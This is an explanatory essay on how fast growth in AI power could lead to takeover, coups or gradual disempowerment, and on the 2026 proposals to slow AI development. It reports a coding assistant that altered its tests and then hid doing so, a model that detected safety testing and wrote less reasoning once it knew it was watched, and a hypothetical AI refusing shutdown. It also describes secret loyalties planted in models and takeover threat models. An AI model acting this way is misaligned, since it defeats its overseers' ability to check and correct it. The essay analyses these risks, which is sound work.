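All these models describe growth in the ability to improve AI or in the quality of AI software, but an agent's power also depends on its position. Forethought distinguishes three things that AI could improve in a feedback loop: the software that runs on existing chips, chip technology, and the number of chips that factories produce. Software feedback is the fastest, because a company can start using an improved model almost immediately. A better chip design has to wait for manufacturing, and a new factory has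 to wait for construction as well. But software feedback alone leaves an AI with the same stock of chips, while the slower kinds would give it more computing power.

AI companies also already turn skill into money and money into computing power. A better model brings in more revenue or investment, which the company spends on chips and data to make the next model better. Cunningham and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, such loops can together sustain acceleration if their strengths add up to more than 1. Acceleration from a software loop with a strength of 0.7 would fade out on its own, but it could continue if the loops through money added another 0.4.

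These wider loops depend on other people agreeing to sell the chips, supply the electricity and permit the building. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to at least 20 American data centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026. Becoming much better at designing its successors would not by itself give an AI system any influence over a planning committee.

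### Whether one thing would explode

Hanson doubts that a small group, or a single AI, could improve itself far faster than everyone else. In a 2008 exchange collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he discussed Douglas Engelbart, a computer scientist who proposed in 1962 to use computers to make tools that would help people make better tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the team did not become radically more productive, even at improving tools, and lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thinks this is because most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them.

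Yudkowsky thought the difference lay partly in how quickly a competitor can use what it produces to improve itself further. A mouse makes a programmer's work easier without making her a better thinker. An AI company might also supply the small insights itself. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has the computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. A model uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a researcher a working day, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. The true number could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's. Such a workforce could replace a community of builders more easily than a community of users, because copies of one model may all overlook the same problems.

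In 2011 Hanson made a more general objection. He imagined someone who discovers a theory of "betterness" and uses it to improve her health, her business and the theory itself, until she can take over the world. Nobody fears this, because there is no general method for making things better. Hanson thinks talk of a theory of intelligence is much the same, since "intelligence" names many different capacities. His objection applies even more clearly to power as the ability to achieve goals, which includes persuading voters, designing chips and curing infections. Improving one of these abilities need not improve the others.

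The feedback doesn't need a method for improving everything, though, because a system could become much better at AI research without becoming better at anything else. Hanson's objection also has less force than it did in 2011, because AI developers have since found something like a general method. Using more computing power in training has raised scores on a wide range of tests at once. But these tests mostly cover computer work, so they don't show whether the same method would make a system better at running a factory or winning an election.

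Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Their condition for accelerating algorithmic progress depends only on the narrow ones. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term. It would mainly benefit tasks whose results a computer can check, such as programming, games and mathematics. The benefits could still spread more widely, for example if a system found a way for AI to learn new tasks from far fewer examples.

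In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Marcus Hutter, who defined universal intelligence with Legg, distinguishes an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence. If a society of digital minds and their surroundings all ran a thousand times faster, outsiders would see a burst of activity, but the minds would do the same thinking as before and notice no change, because everything around them would have sped up equally.

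Intelligence also has an upper limit under Hutter's own measure. AIXI has the highest possible score, so a system with more than half that score could never double its own score. An agent could still reach a very high level of intelligence before growth stopped, and it could go on gaining power afterwards by improving its position, just as a perfect chess player can still acquire more money.

### How strong the feedback is now

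AI systems already do a large share of AI research. According to Anthropic figures reported by Chan and colleagues, AI wrote over 80 per cent of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August, though this second measure relies partly on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

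Even if AI does a large share of the work, research may not go much faster. If a project's tasks had to be done in sequence and AI finished 26 per cent of the work instantly, the project would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes the related point that only evidence from inside the companies, not public tests, can show how much AI is speeding up AI development.

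That evidence is hard to interpret. In a survey Anthropic published in April 2026, its researchers said the model Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would require a gain roughly ten times larger. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this estimate, guessing that progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. If that guess is right and the survey is accurate, Anthropic's progress should already have sped up considerably. It therefore matters whether the researchers overestimated their gains, as Cunningham and colleagues think they very probably did.

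Cunningham and colleagues test most directly whether the feedback can sustain itself. They assume that research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both been tripling each year, so doubling the effort doubles the efficiency. For the feedback to sustain itself, doubling the efficiency must in turn at least double research effort. Since a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch index, each point has to increase research productivity by about 15 per cent. A fourfold gain in productivity, spread over the 16 points by which Claude improved from February 2025 to the release of Claude Opus 4.8, comes to only 9 per cent a point. At that rate, doubling the efficiency increases research effort by only about half.

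Cunningham and colleagues conclude that progress is not yet accelerating by itself, but this result is fragile because it relies on a 2024 estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. They also cite a 2026 estimate of ten times, which would lower the threshold in their formula to about 7 per cent a point, below the observed 9 per cent. The 9 per cent comes from the survey, and would be lower if the real gain in productivity were smaller than the survey suggests. But they also expect each point to become more valuable as models improve, so an average since early 2025 may understate the current figure.

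The overall pace of progress shows little sign of a runaway process so far. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024. But the change roughly coincided with the arrival of models trained to reason at length before answering, which could explain the faster rise without any feedback. In September 2026 Epoch estimated that the score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, close to its earlier figure of 15, so the faster pace has continued without increasing further.

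Forecasts go well beyond these measurements. In a 2025 survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of prediction) estimated the chance that growth in the effective computing power behind AI would become three times as fast by 2029. The median estimate was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

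AI companies could reduce the disagreement by publishing more data. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment in which a company gives its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. This would be expensive, so they also propose asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would add little progress, millions of AI researchers sharing the same chips might not add much more.

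## Why fast growth in power is treated as the central danger

If AI systems became a hundred times as powerful and everyone else did too, nobody would be easier to overpower than before. The fifth step of the argument about AI therefore depends on relative power. An agent escapes correction when it becomes more powerful than those who could correct it, and how soon that happens depends on how much faster its power grows than theirs.

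To illustrate this with invented numbers, suppose that one party's power doubles every 4 months and another's every 12. After *t* months, the first has grown by a factor of 2^(*t*/4) and the second by a factor of 2^(*t*/12). The ratio between them has therefore grown by a factor of

2^(*t*/4 − *t*/12) = 2^(*t*/6).

Suppose one agent's power doubles every six months relative to another's. If the two start out equal, the first is 16 times as powerful as the second after two years. If the first starts with only 1 per cent of the second's power, it catches up after about 40 months.

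| Months from the start | Faster party's power as a share of the slower party's |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 12 | 4% |
| 24 | 16% |
| 36 | 64% |
| 40 | about 100% |
| 48 | 256% |

After two years, the faster-growing party still has less than a sixth of the other's power and may not seem worth worrying about. But it later goes from half as powerful as the other to twice as powerful in 12 months. If the slower party waits until it sees a serious rival, it has about a year to act.

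These figures assume that both rates stay constant and that we can express power as a single number, which the formal measures do only by making debatable choices. But whatever the exact numbers, a party that keeps growing at a faster steady rate will eventually overtake any slower-growing one, however small it starts.

Accelerating growth can also widen the gap in power between two parties on the same path. Suppose one company is always six months behind another, and each doubling of power takes less time than the last. When the follower's power doubles every 12 months, the leader is about 1.4 times as powerful. By the time the follower's power doubles every month, the leader is at least 64 times as powerful. If the doubling time stayed constant, the ratio would too. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse say in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that accelerating growth would make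 a small initial lead proportionally larger.

### From a lead to a decisive strategic advantage

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages great enough for an agent to achieve complete world domination. He thinks the speed of the transition to superintelligence strongly affects whether any project gains such an advantage. If the transition takes days or weeks, the leading project will probably finish before the next one has properly started. If it takes decades, several projects will probably go through it together, and none may ever get far enough ahead to gain a decisive advantage.

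Being much more powerful than an opponent isn't always enough to win. The United States had far more money, factories and aircraft than North Vietnam and still lost the war, because it couldn't use them to get the result it wanted without sacrificing more than it was willing to. An AI system that was 16 times as good at research might have the same problem. It would gain a decisive advantage only if it could turn its research into something that others could not resist or do without, such as control of their weapons or computer networks.

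An agent with a decisive advantage might choose not to use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not try to conquer the world. Bostrom suggests that people in such a position might hold back because they are often unsure they would succeed, have to agree among themselves, and mostly would not value a thousand times more resources a thousand times as much. He thinks these reasons might not restrain an AI system. That depends on the system's goals, so fast growth in power is not enough to show that it would use its advantage.

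MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how a temporary lead could become permanent. Whoever is ahead could seize sources of power that nobody has exploited yet and use them to stay ahead. Dictators have usually depended on supporters who could desert them, and every dictator eventually dies. An AI system doesn't age, can copy itself, and may have reason to ensure that its successors share its goals. Human rulers with automated armies and bureaucracies would still die, but they would have much less to fear from desertion.

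### Less time to correct a mistake

Fast growth would be risky even if nobody pulled ahead, because people take time to notice and fix their mistakes. Suppose regulators need 12 months to discover a fault in an AI system and force its owner to fix it. If the system's power doubles every 12 months, it will be twice as powerful by then. If it doubles every 4 months, it will be 8 times as powerful, and if it doubles every month, about 4,000 times. A fault that was harmless at first might do harm before it is fixed.

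MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. To illustrate this, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that if the Americans had had to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a much riskier course.

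The difficulty with fast growth in power is that people would not think, argue or hold elections any faster. If everything sped up equally, the same history would happen in less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest imagining a century with all of its technological change, but with everyone awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, who takes a day to say hello to another tree.

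AI advisers could help people decide faster, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think they might help a great deal. But an official who has to approve a decision still needs time to read the advice. If she has no time to read it and approves the decision anyway, the AI is in effect deciding for her, and she can't catch its mistakes.

### When one agent's power reduces another's

One agent can gain power without another losing it. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that if any one of them suggested other toppings, the rest would agree. Each friend could bring about any possible order, so each has absolute power over the pizza at the same time.

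Suppose one friend stops deferring and insists on anchovies. The others lose their power over the pizza, but she hasn't gained any, because she could already get anchovies by asking. So people can lose power without anyone else gaining it. If millions of AI systems do whatever people ask, they add greatly to people's power. If the systems stopped deferring, people would lose that power at once, even if the systems had become no more capable.

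Tarsney thinks power must be at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, because one agent has the power to get its outcome only if the others lack the power to prevent it. But he leaves open when an agent would have reason to disempower the others. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales asks what it would mean for AI systems to gain power and for people to lose it, and what else would have to be true for AI systems' gain to lead to people's loss.

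People could also lose power in different ways. They might lose abilities they have now, as they would if a machine took over the farmland they live on. Or they might keep those abilities and even gain new ones, but only for as long as someone else allowed it. For example, a king might hand his government to a regent who doubles the king's allowance and lets him travel wherever he likes. The king could then do more than before, but he couldn't dismiss the regent or do anything if the allowance stopped.

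An AI system that cured every disease and then refused to be switched off would put people in the king's position. They would have more power by most of the formal measures, because they could achieve more of their possible goals. But they would have lost the ability to correct the system if it later did something they hated. The fifth step is about this loss, which might not show up in a measure that only counts what people can currently do.

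### When people hold the power

The argument concerns power from any source, so it also applies to people who control AI. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group could use advanced AI to seize a country. Coups have always needed many people to cooperate, and those people can refuse. In Moscow in August 1991, an elite unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. If machines did the work of soldiers and officials, plotters would need fewer people to agree.

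Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which AI could make a coup easier. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them personally and not to the law. Someone with access to a system's training could give it a secret loyalty, so that it behaved as its owners wanted in every test but favoured one person when it mattered. A few people could also have exclusive access to AI that was far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or designing weapons. Fast growth makes exclusive access more dangerous, because a company that keeps its newest model to itself for six months may gain a much larger lead over everyone else.

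MacAskill and Moorhouse add that a group might not need to take over an existing army. If robots could build factories and more robots, a company could build its own military force, perhaps very quickly. They also think accelerating industrial growth could shift power from democracies to authoritarian states, for example if those states are more willing to ignore environmental rules.

Making an AI system obey its owner doesn't remove this danger and can increase it. In *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, AI governance researcher Stephen Casper tells Shapira that he wants to stop research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. He worries less about a rogue superintelligence than about a handful of companies using very powerful AI to enfeeble the public.

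Abandoning that research would not make coups safe, though. Plotters would have to give the AI real power and remove the people who would otherwise be watching it. If the AI then disobeyed, the plotters might lose control of it along with everyone else. Davidson and his co-authors prefer measures that work against both plotters and rogue systems, such as auditing AI for secret loyalties, training it to refuse to help with a coup, and giving several independent bodies access to the most powerful systems.

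### Are bad goals the real danger?

One objection is that a very powerful agent would be a blessing if its goals matched people's, so the danger comes from bad goals and researchers should concentrate on those. There is plenty of evidence that developers can't yet control their systems' goals. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that developers grow AI systems more than they build them, so nobody can find and correct the line of code that makes one misbehave. He described reports of a programming assistant that altered the tests it was supposed to pass. When users told it to stop, it admitted its mistake, then did the same thing again and hid it.

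That assistant did little harm because it had little power. The damage bad goals do depends on how much power an agent has to pursue them. The July attack on Hugging Face also caused little economic damage, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he thinks a more capable group of agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe.

Speed also affects whether anyone discovers the bad goals in time. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that safety testers were testing it. When it learned that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't say whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. If people can't tell whether a system has good goals, they have to rely on being able to stop it once they find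 out that its goals are bad.

This reply doesn't show that power matters more than goals. If researchers found a reliable way to check a system's goals, most of the reason to fear its power would disappear, unless the danger came from the people directing it. Slowing down would then do serious harm by delaying advances such as new cures. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later.

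### Losing influence without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control without any sudden jump in AI's power, and without any AI system trying to take control. Governments, companies and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. A state that relies on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated, and one that relies on them as soldiers has a reason not to make them too angry. If machines did most of the work and fighting, those reasons would weaken, even if every citizen could still vote.

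These losses could reinforce one another. As people's wages fell, companies would earn more of their money from other companies and their AI systems. They could spend that money lobbying for rules that suited them. AI might also write most of what people read, which would influence what voters asked for. Each step could seem sensible to whoever took it, because an employer who insisted on human staff would lose business to one who didn't, and a government that kept its human officials might fall behind its neighbours.

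A defender of the argument about fast growth could point out that a slow loss gives people time to respond. While they can still vote and strike, they could demand a share in the ownership of AI companies or reserve certain decisions for people. But Kulveit and colleagues describe people gradually losing the means to respond. Voters who wait twenty years may have far less influence over their government than they had at the start, and the loss may never become obvious.

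If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people could lose control even without fast growth, and that risk calls for different remedies. Waiting periods and tests can slow a dangerous jump in power, but they do little to give a government a reason to care about citizens it no longer needs. Slower progress would at least give people more time to create such reasons, for example by changing who owns the machines.

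### Many agents or separate services

A single agent can dominate only if the others can't stop it. If a dozen companies had AI systems of about the same strength, each could resist the others, as states have often done by forming alliances against the strongest. In such a world, as Tarsney says, knowing that power is useful may also help relatively little in predicting what agents would do.

Eric Drexler goes further in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), arguing that AI need not consist of powerful agents. He describes a collection of services that each do a limited task. One might translate documents, another might design a circuit, and others might develop new services. Together they could do anything a superintelligent agent could, including improving AI, without any of them having long-term plans for the world. A company that wants a better chip needs a design and a way to test it,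 but doesn't need a system with goals for what happens to the chip afterwards.

Using separate services instead of agents seems possible and sensible for many tasks, but customers may still want agents. A manager who has to pass work between twenty services will be tempted to buy one system that runs the whole project. Services may also fail to stay separate, as OpenAI's agents did before the attack on Hugging Face.

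Even a stable balance of power between AI systems might not protect people, just as two equally strong armies can keep each other from winning without protecting the farmers whose fields they fight in. If the systems did most of the world's work and held most of its weapons, they could reach an agreement that suited all of them but no humans. The balance would protect people only if some of the systems reliably acted on people's behalf, which again depends on the systems' goals.

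Accelerating growth could also destroy the balance of power between companies. A company six months behind the leader would be a serious rival while power doubled every year, but not once it doubled every month. The others might stop the leader before then, but only if they realised how far ahead it was, and companies don't always reveal what their newest systems can do.

### Preparing to recover

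Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that institutions largely determine how much power a capable system gets, instead recommend resilience, or strengthening society's ability to withstand and recover from harms, including unpredicted ones. A hospital that can run for a week without its computers is safer from a cyberattack, whether it comes from a criminal, a hostile state or an AI system. They oppose limiting powerful AI to a few trusted organisations. Such limits would be hard to enforce, would concentrate power in those organisations, and would leave everyone exposed if one of them failed.

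This is a good argument if the harms come at a rate people can handle. After each attack, the hospital could repair its systems and prepare for the next one. Resilience is also useful in a wide range of futures, so we can start building it before we settle the dispute about growth.

But recovery is possible only if something is left to rebuild and someone is able to rebuild it. A decisive strategic advantage is dangerous because its owner could prevent others from recovering. Defenders also need time. If an attacker's abilities double every four months and a hospital replaces its equipment every five years, the hospital will usually be defending itself with equipment designed for much weaker attackers. AI could help speed up repairs, as Amodei expects, but only where people allow it and can afford it.

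Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly through society, and if they are right, resilience is probably enough. If AI's power could grow very quickly, slowing that growth might be the only way to get enough time to build resilience. The two policies conflict mainly when slowing down means putting a few companies or officials in charge.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

In September 2026, Amodei called on companies to improve AI more slowly. His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown how badly a group of agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

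Amodei thinks slowing AI development would have made little sense in 2023, when the idea became popular, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He thinks they can learn so much from today's models that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three parts. Each leading company would let independent evaluators work inside it with nearly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first part. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed to do the same. Elon Musk also supported the call,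 but thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about an intelligence explosion, because it would take place inside the companies.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed laws including a speed limit on AI building its own successors. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that Anthropic already makes itself wait 14 days, except for safety work, and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

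A required waiting period between models has the most effect when growth is fastest. If a company needs twelve months to build each new model, a three-month wait makes the cycle a quarter longer, but if AI has cut the building time to one month, the same wait makes the cycle four times as long. The company could then go through only about four generations a year, however quickly its systems worked. But the rule would not limit how much better each generation could be, and a company might find ways to improve its existing model that didn't count as building a new one.

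Christiano thinks the danger is closer and greater than most people assume. He defines a takeover as a situation where AI systems pursue goals and control what happens on Earth, as people do today. Even the president of the United States could then no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the American military. In his November lectures, he said there was a high risk of this within three years, and some risk even within 6 to 12 months. If companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, he would put the chance of a takeover at about 50%. He admits that this is subjective, since there is no quantitative model of a takeover and no set of similar cases to compare it with.

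He expects fast growth partly because of recent progress in mathematics. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he argued that AI had produced more progress in mathematics in October than there had been in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if the same occurred in machine learning. He accepts that machine learning is messier and needs more computing power. A new way of training AI may also take months to test, while a proof only needs to be checked, so a jump in mathematics is weak evidence that machine learning will follow.

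Christiano wants to slow down now partly because slowing down may be much harder later. In an interview with Patel, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano says that if a company built a very powerful system and then delayed using it for safety reasons, there is a good chance it would be stolen or leak. The company would then have given up its lead without preventing the system's use. He therefore thinks companies need to improve their security before they build systems that would be dangerous if stolen or leaked.

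### Objections to slowing down

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the September plan, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". This uses the same argument about relative power to reach the opposite conclusion. If a lead in AI could be decisive, a country has reason to speed up its own development as well as to slow everyone down. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* saw Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China and protect American dominance.

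Each side's fear of the other makes it hard to slow down alone. In the invented example, if a country's power doubles every four months and it stops for six months while its rival continues, the rival's relative power grows to 2.8 times what it was. With a six-week delay, it would grow by only about 27 per cent. Amodei rejects a general pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would protect the American lead by restricting exports of advanced chips to China and preventing the theft of models. These measures could give the United States time to slow down safely, but they also give China a reason to think that the *Global Times* is right.

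Companies face the same problem. Rodriguez points out that a company may lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals if it waits, so none wants to go first, even if all agree that slowing down would be safer. In 2025, OpenAI changed its safety rules to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

Some critics think Amodei is asking for too little. Representative Ro Khanna, quoted in The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026), wants a ban on AI that improves itself and criminal penalties for companies whose systems break the law. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi supports much of the plan but doubts that its tests and audits would be effective. He says companies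 have not given evaluators the full access they promised, because they want to protect their intellectual property. He also sees no explanation of why Amodei believes Anthropic can build superintelligence safely, or that it would notice in time if it could not.

Others object to who would be in charge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that unrestricted competition leads to the worst outcomes but doesn't think the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow down. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could shut it down. He adds that rules only large companies can afford to follow would keep out new competitors. Both objections apply the argument about power to the proposed remedy. An agency strong enough to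 stop any AI company would itself be very powerful, so somebody would have to be able to correct it.

Finally, some people reject the estimates of risk. Jensen Huang, a co-founder of the chip company Nvidia, said that Geoffrey Hinton's figure of 10 per cent was "not grounded on science", according to Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026). Christiano more or less concedes this about his own numbers. But nobody can show that the risk is negligible if nobody can calculate it. Whether to slow AI down now then depends on how much people would lose by delaying, how bad a takeover would be, and whether they could still slow AI down later if they waited for better evidence.
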